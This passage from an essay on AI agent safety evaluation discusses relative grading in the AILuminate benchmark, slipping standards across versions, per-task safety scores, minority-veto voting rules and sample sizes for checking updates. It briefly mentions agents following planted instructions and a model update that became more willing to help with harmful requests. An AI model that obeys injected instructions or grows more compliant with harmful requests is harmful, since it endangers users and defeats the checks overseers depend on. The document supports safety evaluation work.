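| Very Good | At most half the reference's rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's rate |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times the reference's rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference's rate |

The reference consists of the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and its violation rate is the higher of their two rates. This guarantees that at least two such models get a Good or better, but nobody had to show that either is acceptable. Only the top grade has a fixed limit on violations. A system can get a Good while violating the rules in almost 3% of its answers if the reference's rate is 2%, or in almost 15% if the reference's rate is 10%.

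MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that a grade of Good means a competitive level of safety "given the present state of the art". The benchmark's designers also want the overall grade to help nontechnical people decide whether to release or buy a system. To make that decision, they would also need to know the system's violation rate and have a view on what rate is tolerable.

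The designers argue that comparing systems makes evaluator errors matter less, because the reference's score has the same bias. This works if the evaluators inflate every rate by the same factor. But if they wrongly flag 2% of acceptable answers, a system with a true rate of 1% and a reference with a true rate of 2% would score about 3% and 4%. The ratio would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, and the system's grade would drop from Very Good to Good. A system with no unacceptable answers would score 2% and miss the top grade.

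### How standards slip

A series of comparisons can lower the standard even if each one looks reasonable. Suppose a company releases a new version of its agent every month and allows each version to trail its predecessor by up to 30 Elo points. Each version trails by 20, so it passes. After a year, the agent is 240 points below the original, and its odds of failing have multiplied by four. If the original failed on 1% of tasks, the current version fails on 3.9%, by the reference formula. Medical researchers worry about the same process, which they call biocreep, when each slightly worse drug becomes the comparison for the next.

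The remedy is to compare every version with the original as well as with its predecessor. The rail rule that a reference must still qualify for approval also protects against the original becoming inadequate. For example, an agent that resisted the planted instructions used last year may follow newer ones.

A reference that follows the state of the art, as MLCommons' does, will usually become stricter as models improve, but it becomes more lenient if all systems get worse together. If a new type of attack raised every system's violation rate from 2% to 20%, they would all still get a "Good" rating.

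### Rare but severe harm

Even a well-measured failure rate is an average, so it can conceal where the failures are. Suppose Alder has a 2% chance of failing on each of 50 tasks. Birch never fails on 49 of them and always fails on the last one, which is paying invoices. Both have a failure rate of 2%, and an accurate judge would give them equal ratings, whether or not ties were allowed. But a company could use Birch safely by keeping it away from invoices, while no such rule would make Alder safe.

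BOA, the search system that Lin and colleagues built, gives each task its own score, which makes such differences visible. For a given prompt and set-up, the safety score is

S = (total probability of the safe trajectories) / (total probability of all trajectories considered)

The search ignores very unlikely trajectories, so a score of 1 means only that it found nothing unsafe among the likelier ones. A lower score can come with an example of the failure. The score also depends on an AI judge's labels, but it is an absolute measure, and an evaluator can report the scores on the worst tasks as well as the average.

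A standard for agents can also set separate limits by severity, for instance 1% for harm that the user can undo and 0.01% for harm that nobody can undo. The second limit is very hard to verify by testing because it would take about 30,000 tasks with no such failure. For the worst outcomes, an evaluator may prefer to exclude an agent after one confirmed case, regardless of its rating.

### Letting a minority veto an agent

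*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies how a group should decide which options are acceptable. Each voter ranks the options and says which ones they approve, so voters can reject options as well as rank them. The result can include all, some or none of the options, whereas a ranking always has a winner.

The simplest rule accepts every option that a large enough share of voters approves, such as half. Dong and colleagues prove that, under a few mild conditions, such approval thresholds are the only rules that judge each option without regard to the others. Judging each option separately suits a fixed safety standard, but an approval threshold allows a majority to accept an agent that seriously harms a minority.

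The disapproval veto core protects minorities by letting a group of s voters out of n block an option if they all disapprove of it and the share of options they all prefer to it is greater than 1 − s/n. The approval-weighted veto core replaces n with the number of voters who approve the option, which makes unpopular options easier to block. It also never accepts an option that fewer than half the voters approve.

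Suppose ten colleagues consider Alder, Birch and Cedar, the three agents from the shared-folder example. Those who object to Alder rank it last of the three, and everyone else approves it. The table shows how many objectors it takes to block Alder under each rule, first with these three agents and then after someone adds three more that everyone ranks below Alder.

| Rule | Three agents | Six agents |
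|---|---|---|
| At least half must approve | 6 | 6 |
| Disapproval veto core | 4 | 7 |
| Approval-weighted veto core | 3 | 5 |

The vetoes protect a minority when there are three agents. Adding worse agents weakens the vetoes because Alder is no longer near the bottom of the list, even though the objectors' disapproval of Alder doesn't depend on which other agents are included. A developer could exploit this by entering a few reckless agents.

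Dong et al. also consider withholding acceptance from an option when a decisively better one exists. If all ten colleagues approve Birch, this rule would exclude any agent that some of them reject. This is a good reason to choose Birch, but it doesn't show that the other agents are unsafe.

Dong and colleagues tried the rules on five datasets, including 319 cases in which people ranked four AI answers to ethical questions and could flag answers as unacceptable. The half-approval rule accepted an answer that a minority should have been able to block in 50 cases. The disapproval veto core accepted an answer that fewer than half the people approved in 52. The approval-weighted version did neither, as its design guarantees. They assume that voters are honest, which may be optimistic if a rival's employees are among them. A veto also can't protect against a danger that no voter noticed.

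### When a relative result is enough

Some decisions don't require an absolute standard. If a company has to use either Alder or Birch, it only needs to know which one does less harm on its own tasks. Usually it can also choose neither, so it also needs to know how much harm the better one would do.

If an employee does the work now and the company is satisfied with their record, the employee can serve as the reference. But an agent with the same failure rate may still be unacceptable, because it might clean up a thousand folders in the time the employee needs for one, and so do a thousand times as much damage.

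Comparison also works well for checking an update, because the company has already accepted the old version. The evaluator should decide beforehand how much worse the new version may be, then show that it stays within that margin. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because even if the versions split 100 decisive verdicts evenly, the new one could still be 68 rating points worse, with odds of failing almost 50% higher.

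Ruling out a small increase in the failure rate takes many tasks when failures are rare. Suppose the old version fails on 1% of tasks, the new one is equally safe, and their failures are independent. The evaluator needs about 3,200 tasks for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the failure rate, and about 47,000 for the same chance of ruling out a rise to 1.2%.

The comparison also has to be about safety. An update can please voters and still make a model more willing to help with harmful requests, as one did in *RSI Arena*. A useful check of an update needs tasks on which the old version could have done harm, and judges who look for that harm instead of picking the answer they prefer.
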